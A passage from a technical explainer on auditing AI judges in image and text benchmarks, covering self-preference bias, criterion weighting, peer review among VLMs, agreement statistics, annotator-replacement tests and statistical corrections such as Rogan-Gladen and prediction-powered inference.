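If a neutral party fixes the weights before any outputs exist, the effect of changed weights and the interaction both disappear. In the example, B goes from leading by 1.0 to trailing A by 0.12, although B's inflated scores still make the gap look smaller than it is. Fixing the weights early achieves less if B chooses them, because weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 help B just as much in this comparison whether it sets them before or after the outputs exist. Designers who reuse a benchmark have also usually seen how earlier models performed, and those results may influence even the weights they choose in advance.

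Hiding the weights prevents the judge from being most lenient on the criteria worth the most points. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, may hide them, but accounts differ. According to Pombal and colleagues, its judge cannot see the weights. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, indicate that the original grading template puts the points in front of each criterion. The two descriptions may refer to different versions of the prompt.

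A criterion's wording can reveal part of its weight even when the number is hidden. Some HealthBench criteria describe dangerous mistakes, and a judge can tell that meeting them lowers the score. Pombal and colleagues found stronger self-preference on such negative criteria than on positive ones. Hiding the weights also does little if the judge chose them in an earlier query, because it will probably still favor the same criteria when it scores.

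### Separating the jobs

Another option is to let models draft the criteria but leave the weights to people. In JHealthBench-L, a Japanese adaptation of part of HealthBench, GPT-5.5 suggested changes to the criteria but had to keep each criterion's point value. Physicians could then change both the criteria and the points. They accepted the model's proposal for 80.7% of the criteria, but Hisada and colleagues conclude that adjusting weights and restructuring criteria still required specialist judgment.

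*RubricBench* (2026) reports that text judges were about 85% accurate with rubrics written by people, about 27 percentage points higher than with rubrics they wrote themselves. The gap includes the effect of missing and badly chosen criteria, so it doesn't measure the value of human weights alone.

If human weights are too expensive, one model can set the weights and another can do the scoring, with neither related to the models being ranked. Their biases may then partly cancel. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes a system in which a frontier model extracts the rubric from an exam once and cheaper models grade the answers. The choice of grader accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and there was no sign that graders favored their own model family. However, nearly all the benefit of the rubric came from the official answer. A request for an attractive poster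 has no official answer, so separating the jobs may work less well for generated images. It may also be hard to find capable judges unrelated to the ranked models when every major developer has entered one.

A benchmark can avoid self-preference by excluding the judge from the ranking, but the judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* favoured related models almost as much as themselves. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models that solve more problems tend to judge more accurately, so designers who exclude the judge may have to choose between leaving the strongest model out of the ranking and using a weaker judge.

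Publishing every criterion score lets readers apply their own weights, but it doesn't correct the scores. With realism fixed at 0.2, A should beat B whenever accuracy has a weight above 0.52. A reader using B's inflated scores would put the threshold at 0.58 and wrongly favour B when the weight is between 0.52 and 0.58. Reweighting is also impossible if the criteria change with every prompt, and it can't correct a ranking that doesn't come from the scores. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges scored five criteria but then ranked the answers on overall clinical judgment, which didn't have to follow the scores.

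### Peer review among VLMs

Peer review ranks every model without letting any model grade itself. Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *UPME* with six VLMs, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each image, one model writes a question, two others answer it, and the first model compares their answers. Comparing answers in pairs keeps a model from gaining by judging harshly. If each model's score were instead the average of the scores the other models gave it, a harsh judge would lower every score except its own.

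UPME combines the reviewer's verdicts on correctness and visual understanding with a CLIP score for how well the answer matches the image. The designers set the weights at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. An optimisation procedure gives more influence to reviewers that score well themselves. On the MMStar benchmark, UPME's scores correlated at 0.944 with the models' scores on the human-annotated questions, compared with 0.725 for ordinary peer review and 0.878 for GPT-4o as the only judge.

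Self-preference also fell, from 0.257 under ordinary peer review to 0.076, on a measure where 0 means no association between the verdict and the reviewer's identity. Since UPME doesn't let models review their own answers, the remaining bias is presumably towards models from the same family. The paper gives the example of GPT-4o mini preferring an answer from GPT-4o. The six models included two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so a reviewer could still write a question that suited the other model from its company and then judge that model's answer.

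Giving high scorers more influence assumes that they are better judges. Zhang, Ning and colleagues found some support for this. Giving more influence to models that did well on the human-annotated questions raised the correlation from 0.725 to 0.807, and giving them less lowered it to 0.607. But in UPME, a model's influence depends on how its peers judge it. If most reviewers favor a certain style, models that write in that style score higher and gain more influence over the other models' scores.

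Peer review doesn't show which weights are right either. When the researchers changed them from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the correlation between scores fell only from 0.94 to 0.93. They describe the method as relatively insensitive to small changes, but the correlation between rankings fell from 0.94 to 0.72. With six models, a rank correlation of 0.94 corresponds to one swap between neighbours, while 0.72 means that several models are out of place.

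## Checking a judge against human ratings

A judge's errors distort a ranking when they favour some models over others. Where no program can check the outputs, auditors usually use human ratings to detect this bias. People rate a sample of the outputs, and the auditors measure how well the judge agrees with them, decide whether it can replace them, and correct its scores for the remaining errors. Most of the statistics below come from work on text-only judges, but they apply equally to VLMs.

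### Choosing what people rate

The sample has to include outputs from every ranked model, because a judge can be accurate on average and still be too lenient with one of them. Each model also needs enough outputs that people consider wrong, because self-preference appears mainly when the judge passes a failure. Strong models have few failures, and in the study by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5's code failed 5.8% of the tests. At that rate, auditors would need to check about 1,700 outputs to find 100 failures. Choosing difficult prompts finds failures faster, but the judge's error rate on those prompts may not apply to the rest.

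Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, shows how to keep human ratings fair in an audit. The study compares images from two versions of the same generator. It collected 6,371 labels from three people, none of whom was the author or knew the hypotheses. In the main comparison, they saw the images in random order without knowing which version had made them. The same person labelled both images for a prompt, so a rater's strictness affected both versions equally.

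Several people should rate every output, or at least a good share of the outputs. With a single rater, auditors can't tell the judge's errors from the rater's. Most of Bhatnagar's images got one label, but at least 100 in each round got two. On one set of 100 images, two raters gave the same verdict 98 times. On another, the third rater agreed with one of those two 93 times.

The number of prompts also matters. Bhatnagar originally planned a human comparison on only 80 prompts. In that comparison, one version was 1.3 percentage points behind the other, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.8 points behind to 6.3 ahead, which is too wide to be useful. With 398 prompts, the gap was 5.5 points and the interval ran from 10.3 to 0.8 points behind.

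If a model sets the weights, people need to judge them separately, preferably before seeing any outputs. They could compare the criteria in pairs, as ICW has a model do. Ratings of overall quality alone don't show why a judge disagrees with people, since it may have misjudged the image or weighted the criteria differently. If raters and judge give the same criterion scores to the two candle pictures from WISE, but the judge prefers the burning candle and the raters prefer the unlit one, the disagreement must come from the weights. A regression on the raters' overall verdicts can also estimate the weights they applied. Neither of the VLM audits described below collected human weights.

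### What agreement statistics miss

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which the judge and the raters give the same verdict. It can be high by chance. If people pass 90% of the images and a judge passes 90% at random, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In this example, an agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0 and an agreement of 91% gives 0.5.

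Kappa doesn't show which model benefits from the judge's errors. Suppose a judge grades its own outputs and a rival's, and both models are right 60% of the time. The judge passes 95% of the correct outputs from either model, but it fails 90% of the rival's wrong outputs and only 75% of its own. It agrees with people on 93% of the rival's outputs and 87% of its own, for an overall agreement of 90% and a kappa of 0.79. Most researchers would be happy with those figures, but the judge passes 67% of its own outputs and 61% of the rival's, a six-point lead over a model that is equally accurate.

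For whole rankings, researchers often use Kendall's τ:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs of models that the judge and the raters put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Eleven models make 55 pairs. Suppose a judge ranks the other models as the raters do but moves itself from fourth place to first. Only three pairs change order, so τ is still high, at (52 − 3)/55 = 0.89, even though the benchmark ranks the wrong model first.

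Some reliability statistics need no human labels. One is KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank a set of responses. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examined KR-20 using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, which checked short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers so that the correct verdict on every item was known. On the 180 answers with usable output, KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality, so little can be inferred about the judge from a value of 0.52.

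The two error rates were much more informative. The judge accepted 10.4% of claims missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting a few items might remove many of the errors. A self-graded benchmark would need the same two rates for each model it ranks.

Human raters also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match them. Suppose two raters each give the right verdict on 85% of yes/no questions, with independent errors. They will agree 74.5% of the time. A judge that matches one of them 75% of the time may therefore be as good as another person, and even a perfect judge would match that rater only 85% of the time.

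*RubricRM* gives a rough measure of how much this matters for images. Its researchers had three experts relabel pairs of generated images from an older test, GenAI-Bench, and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed with the original label. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 73.9% on the original pairs to 84.8% on the ones they kept, and GPT-5.4's rose from 64.2% to 74.2%. Some of the increase comes from removing wrong labels, but some probably comes from removing close pairs that the judges may really have gotten wrong, so the higher figures overstate the judges' accuracy.

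MMRB2 gives a more current picture. The table shows how often judges picked the image that people preferred, as *RubricRM* reports it.

| Judge | Generated images | Edited images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| RubricRM, larger model | 72.0% | 75.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2% | 63.4% |

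With 1,000 pairs per task, each figure has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so the top three are hard to separate. Some newer models may be better judges. *VIEScore2* (2026) reports 61.4% on generated images and 61.9% on edited ones for GPT-5.6 Terra. These figures are lower than GPT-5.4's, but they come from scoring the images on a scale instead of comparing them directly. Qwen3-VL-8B, which appears in both studies, reached 56.6% and 57.9% with scale scores, about 5 points less than in direct comparisons. The format could explain much of GPT-5.6 Terra's lower result.

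All of these figures average over the generators that made the images, so they don't show whether a judge favours one of them.

### When a judge can replace a rater

No accuracy figure says by itself whether a judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with individual people. Their test asks whether the judge represents a group of raters about as well as a member of the group does. It needs at least three raters who have all rated the same 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

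1. Leave out one rater. For each item, calculate how many of the remaining raters gave the same verdict as the judge, and how many gave the same verdict as the rater left out. For numerical scores, use the distance between scores instead.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as that rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. A tie counts towards both shares.
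3. Subtract a margin, ε, from the rater's share, because human ratings cost more. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly larger than what remains.
4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct the results for the number of tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose three people rate an image as pass, pass and fail, and the judge passes it. If the third rater is left out, the judge matches both remaining raters and the third rater matches neither, so the judge does better. If the first rater is left out, the judge and the first rater each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

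Suppose the judge does better than the third rater on 16 of 100 images, does worse on 12, and ties on the other 72. The shares are 88% for the judge and 84% for the rater. With no margin, this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.23), so the judge doesn't win against this rater. With ε = 0.1, it does (p = 0.005). With this margin and enough images, a judge slightly worse than the rater could also win, so the choice of ε matters a great deal.

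Calderon and colleagues tested six models from around 2024 on ten datasets, two of which included images. On nine of the ten, at least one combination of model and prompting method passed.

Many datasets don't meet the test's requirements, because different people rate different items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published a version for this situation in November 2026. It needs at least three ratings per item but doesn't need to know who gave them. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of the items, and draws the same number of human ratings for each. It then makes a copy of these ratings in which the judge's rating replaces one of the human ones for every item. For both sets it calculates Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, which can handle any number of raters. If R is the agreement among people and R′ is the agreement in the mixed set,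 the test calculates

R′ − R + c(1 − R)

with c = 0.1 by default and an adjustment for the number of ratings per item. The judge passes if this is above zero in at least about 95% of the samples.

The last term allows the judge to increase disagreement by up to 10%. If human agreement is 0.6, disagreement is 0.4, and agreement in the mixed set may fall to 0.56. If human agreement is 0.2, agreement in the mixed set may fall to 0.12. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that the raters share little judgment for the judge to preserve. About 100 items are often enough.

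The study covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Eleven of the datasets didn't meet the older tests' requirements. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When each model used the best of several prompts, that rose to 95. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the dataset, so a judge that passes on captions still needs to be tested on edited images.

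Both tests have two weaknesses for self-graded benchmarks. First, they average over all items, and in a balanced sample from twelve models only one item in twelve is the judge's own output. Leniency toward those outputs could disappear in the average, so auditors would need to test them separately. Second, the tests compare the judge with one member of a group of human raters, whereas a benchmark usually replaces the whole group with one judge. Different people's errors partly cancel out, but a single judge may make the same error on every image of a certain kind.

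### Correcting the scores

If auditors know how often the judge makes each kind of error, they can estimate the scores that people would have given. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct outputs that it passes. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong outputs that it fails. If a share θ of a model's outputs is correct, the judge passes

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

of them, where the first term counts correct outputs and the second counts wrong ones that slip through. Solving for θ gives

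θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. To estimate q₀ and q₁, people label a calibration set of outputs that the judge has also graded.

The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. The first formula is the same as p = Jθ + (1 − q₀), so a judge with a J of 0.7 shrinks every real difference between models to 70% of its size. This is one way a judge can compress the scale, as several did on HealthBench.

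The formula works only with the right error rates for each model. In the earlier example, sensitivity is 0.95 for both models, and specificity is 0.75 on the judge's own outputs and 0.90 on the rival's. The judge reports 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 67% for itself and 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 61% for the rival. An auditor who combines the two sets of labels would find a specificity of 0.825 and a J of 0.775, and would correct the scores to

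(0.67 − 0.175) / 0.775 = 63.9% and (0.61 − 0.175) / 0.775 = 56.1%

With a separate specificity for each model, the results are

(0.67 − 0.25) / 0.70 = 60% and (0.61 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 60%

| | Judge's own model | Rival | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Judge's verdicts | 67% | 61% | 6 |
| Corrected with pooled specificity | 63.9% | 56.1% | 7.7 |
| Corrected for each model | 60% | 60% | 0 |

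The pooled correction always widens the false gap because it subtracts the same number from both models' scores and divides both by the same J, which is less than 1 for any imperfect judge. It can never change the order of two models, so it can't remove self-preference.

Fiedler (2026) studied this problem in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using real answers to text questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged answers by two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, while Gemma 4 had 0.18 and 0.53. A correction that used the same judge error rates for both answering models ranked the wrong one higher with high confidence.

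Gemma 4 judges Gemma 3's answers less accurately than other models' answers, and Mistral Large shows nearly the same difference. Gemma 4 may favor its own model family, but since Mistral Large comes from a different developer, Gemma 3's biology errors may instead be harder to detect. The correction needs separate error rates in either case.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. A clear difference rules out a shared correction. Without a clear difference, a shared correction can still be unsafe, because sensitivity and specificity must each match across the models. Suppose the judge in the example also passed only 80% of the rival's correct outputs. J would then be 0.70 for both models, but the judge would pass 67% of its own outputs and 52% of the rival's.

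### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't estimate the two error rates. It measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on the labelled outputs, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the rest:

θ = judge's average on unlabelled outputs − average of (judge's score − human score) on labelled outputs

In the example, the judge overrates its own model by 7 points and the rival by 1. Subtracting each error from that model's score gives 60% for both. Pooling the labels would subtract 4 points from each score and leave the false 6-point gap unchanged.

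This method also works for scores on a scale, including weighted overall scores. If the human score uses people's criterion scores and weights, the correction covers errors in both the judge's scores and its weights. In the previous section, generator B turned a deficit of 0.4 into a lead of 1.0 by choosing the weights and inflating its own scores. If people graded a representative sample with the reference weights, they would find that B's lead was overstated by an average of 1.4, and subtracting this would restore A's lead of 0.4. The correction wouldn't show how much of the error came from the weights.

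Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the two methods and a refinement called PPI++, which estimates

θ = human average on labelled outputs + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled outputs − judge's average on labelled outputs)

Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, while λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. The best value depends on how well the judge's scores predict the human ones, so a poor judge has little influence. For pass/fail verdicts, Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction in large samples.

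A confidence interval shows how precise a corrected score is. It has to allow for chance in both the outputs that the judge graded and the smaller number that people labelled. For the correction from sensitivity and specificity, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

where n is the number of outputs that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled outputs that people found wrong and correct. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this in each direction. Dividing by J² means that a weak judge gives a wide interval even after a perfect correction of its average.

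Suppose that, for each model in the example, people label 100 outputs and the judge alone grades another 1,000. The standard formulas give these margins of error, in percentage points:

| Method | Judge's own model | Rival | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels only | ±9.6 | ±9.6 | ±13.6 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | ±9.9 | ±6.9 | ±12.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.5 | ±6.0 | ±9.6 |
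| PPI++ with the best λ | ±6.9 | ±5.6 | ±8.9 |

For the judge's own model, correcting the 1,000 verdicts for the judge's sensitivity and specificity gives a slightly less precise estimate than using the 100 human labels alone. PPI++ is more precise, but its margin of ±8.9 points is still too wide to distinguish a six-point lead from a tie. With ten times as many human labels and judge verdicts, the margin would be ±2.8 points. Grading both models on the same prompts usually narrows the interval for the gap between their scores, because difficult prompts lower both.

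Lee and colleagues suggest reducing the number of labels needed by starting with a small pilot of about ten correct and ten wrong outputs to see which kind of error is more common. People then label more of whichever outputs, correct or wrong, contribute more uncertainty. In the example, those would be the wrong outputs for the judge's own model. But nobody knows which outputs are wrong until someone has checked them.

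Lee and colleagues show that the older formula stays valid when the labelled set and the benchmark contain different proportions of correct and wrong outputs, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in that case, so it needs a random sample of the benchmark's outputs. But the older formula's assumption of equal error rates can also fail, for example if the labelled images contain obvious mistakes and the benchmark's images contain subtle ones.

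### Two audits of VLM judges

*When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) tested whether VLM judges pick images that people rate highly. The audit used 300 prompts about everyday life in ten countries, such as a family lunch in Chile, with three or four generated images for each. People had rated each image 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it fitted its prompt. The judge saw the prompt and the images and chose one, then chose twice more with the images in a different order.

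The main judge, Qwen3-VL-4B, chose images with an average human rating of 0.770. Choosing at random would have given 0.730, and always choosing the best image would have given 0.929. Images chosen by CLIP similarity, the kind of automatic metric that VLM judges were meant to improve on, averaged 0.799. Part of the problem was that the judge picked the first image 49% of the time, compared with the 28% expected by chance. For the Chilean lunch, it always chose whichever image came first, so the rating of its choice was 0, 0.5 or 0.83 depending only on the order.

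The judge, Qwen, made the same choice in all three image orders for 121 prompts, and on those it beat random choice by 0.141. On the other 179, it did slightly worse than random. Seo also compared Qwen's choices with those of a second VLM, SmolVLM2. But Qwen did 0.060 worse than random on the 59 prompts where the two models agreed, and 0.064 better where they disagreed. Both models favoured images that came early, so they often agreed because they shared a bias.

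These are small models, and increasing the size helped a lot. The 8B version of Qwen showed almost no preference for the first image and beat random choice by 0.097, more than CLIP did. The check for consistent choices mostly rejected good decisions from this judge, because even the judge's inconsistent choices were better than random. A check that works for one judge may therefore be useless for the model that replaces it.

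In the second audit, from November 2026, Bhatnagar tested whether it is better to train an image generator with reinforcement learning or to draw 16 images from the untrained model and have a VLM pick the best. InternVL3.5-8B picked the images, and a different model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was the main VLM judge. On 398 prompts, people found the picked image correct 70.4% of the time and the trained model's image correct 75.9% of the time. The VLM judge's figures were 77.1% for the picked image and 76.6% for the trained model's, so they don't show the trained model's lead.

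The judge passed 95.0% of the correct images from each system. But it also passed 34.7% of the picker's wrong images, compared with 18.8% of the trained model's. As in the worked example, the judge's sensitivity is the same for both systems but its specificity differs. A pooled correction would fail here too, because combining the errors for both systems and applying the formula puts the picked images 0.7 points ahead, when people put them 5.5 points behind.

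Bhatnagar attributes the leniency to how the images were selected. The picker preferred each one to 15 others, so the wrong ones tend to contain mistakes that a VLM overlooks. If this explanation is right, testing a judge on random images would miss the problem. The problem would also matter for any benchmark in which developers use a VLM to choose the images they submit.

Bhatnagar had two more VLMs judge the same images. Idefics3-8B comes from another developer and uses a language model from a different family. Qwen3-VL-32B is four times the size of the main judge. The table shows the share of wrong images that each judge passed.

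| Judge | Wrong images chosen by the picker | Wrong images from the trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.7% | 18.8% |
| Idefics3-8B | 32.2% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.1% | 14.6% |

In a second round with a new draw of images, the difference was even larger for all three VLMs. Researchers using the three as a panel would have found that they largely agreed, and would have taken this as support for the wrong result. Agreement between judges, even those from different model families, is useful evidence that they are right only if their errors are independent, and checking this requires human labels.

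Another kind of automatic judge was wrong in the opposite direction. It detected objects in the image and checked their number, colour and position, much like the program that supplied the training reward. It passed 89.7% of the trained model's correct images but only 78.9% of the correct images chosen by the picker, and measured a gap of 10.8 points, about twice the human figure. Most of the difference in pass rates came from prompts that specified colours. A judge can therefore favour a model because the judge resembles the model's training reward, even if they don't share a developer.

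### The limits of human ratings

These audits treat human verdicts as the truth, but people make mistakes and disagree. In Bhatnagar's study, two researchers who work on VLMs made nearly all the labels. The study counted the prompts that only one of the two generators could solve. The untrained model alone solved three by the first rater's labels, and five after the raters agreed on rules for disputed colours and counts. That didn't change the conclusion, but such rules could decide the winner in a closer contest.

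About three people rated each image in Seo's audit. With so few ratings, the highest average may be partly due to luck, so the figure of 0.929 for the best possible choice is probably too high. Seo also points out that hiding the generators' names doesn't hide their visual style. Raters who recognise a style could favour it, as a judge could.

The correction formulas can't detect errors that the raters share. Suppose a generator makes polished images, and people overlook a fifth of its mistakes. If it is right 60% of the time, people will rate it at 68%, and any score corrected to match their ratings will also be 68%. More labels would only narrow the confidence interval around 68%. Clear rules, enough time and raters who know the subject can reduce such errors, especially for images like medical scans or charts.

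A judge can also match the average rater while disagreeing with a minority. Omar and colleagues note that a model can pass their test this way, and suggest running it separately for each group of raters if those differences matter. For pictures of everyday life in a country, it may be worth testing the judge separately against the ratings of people who live there.

There may be no correct set of criteria weights. In the original comparison of generators A and B, with the weight of realism fixed at 0.2, A ranks first if accuracy has a weight above 0.52. Suppose six of ten raters would give accuracy a weight of 0.6 and the other four would give it 0.35. The average is 0.50, so a benchmark using average human weights would rank B first, although six raters' own weights favour A. Reporting how many raters' weights put each model first would show this, and the same count could be reported alongside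 a ranking based on weights a VLM chose.
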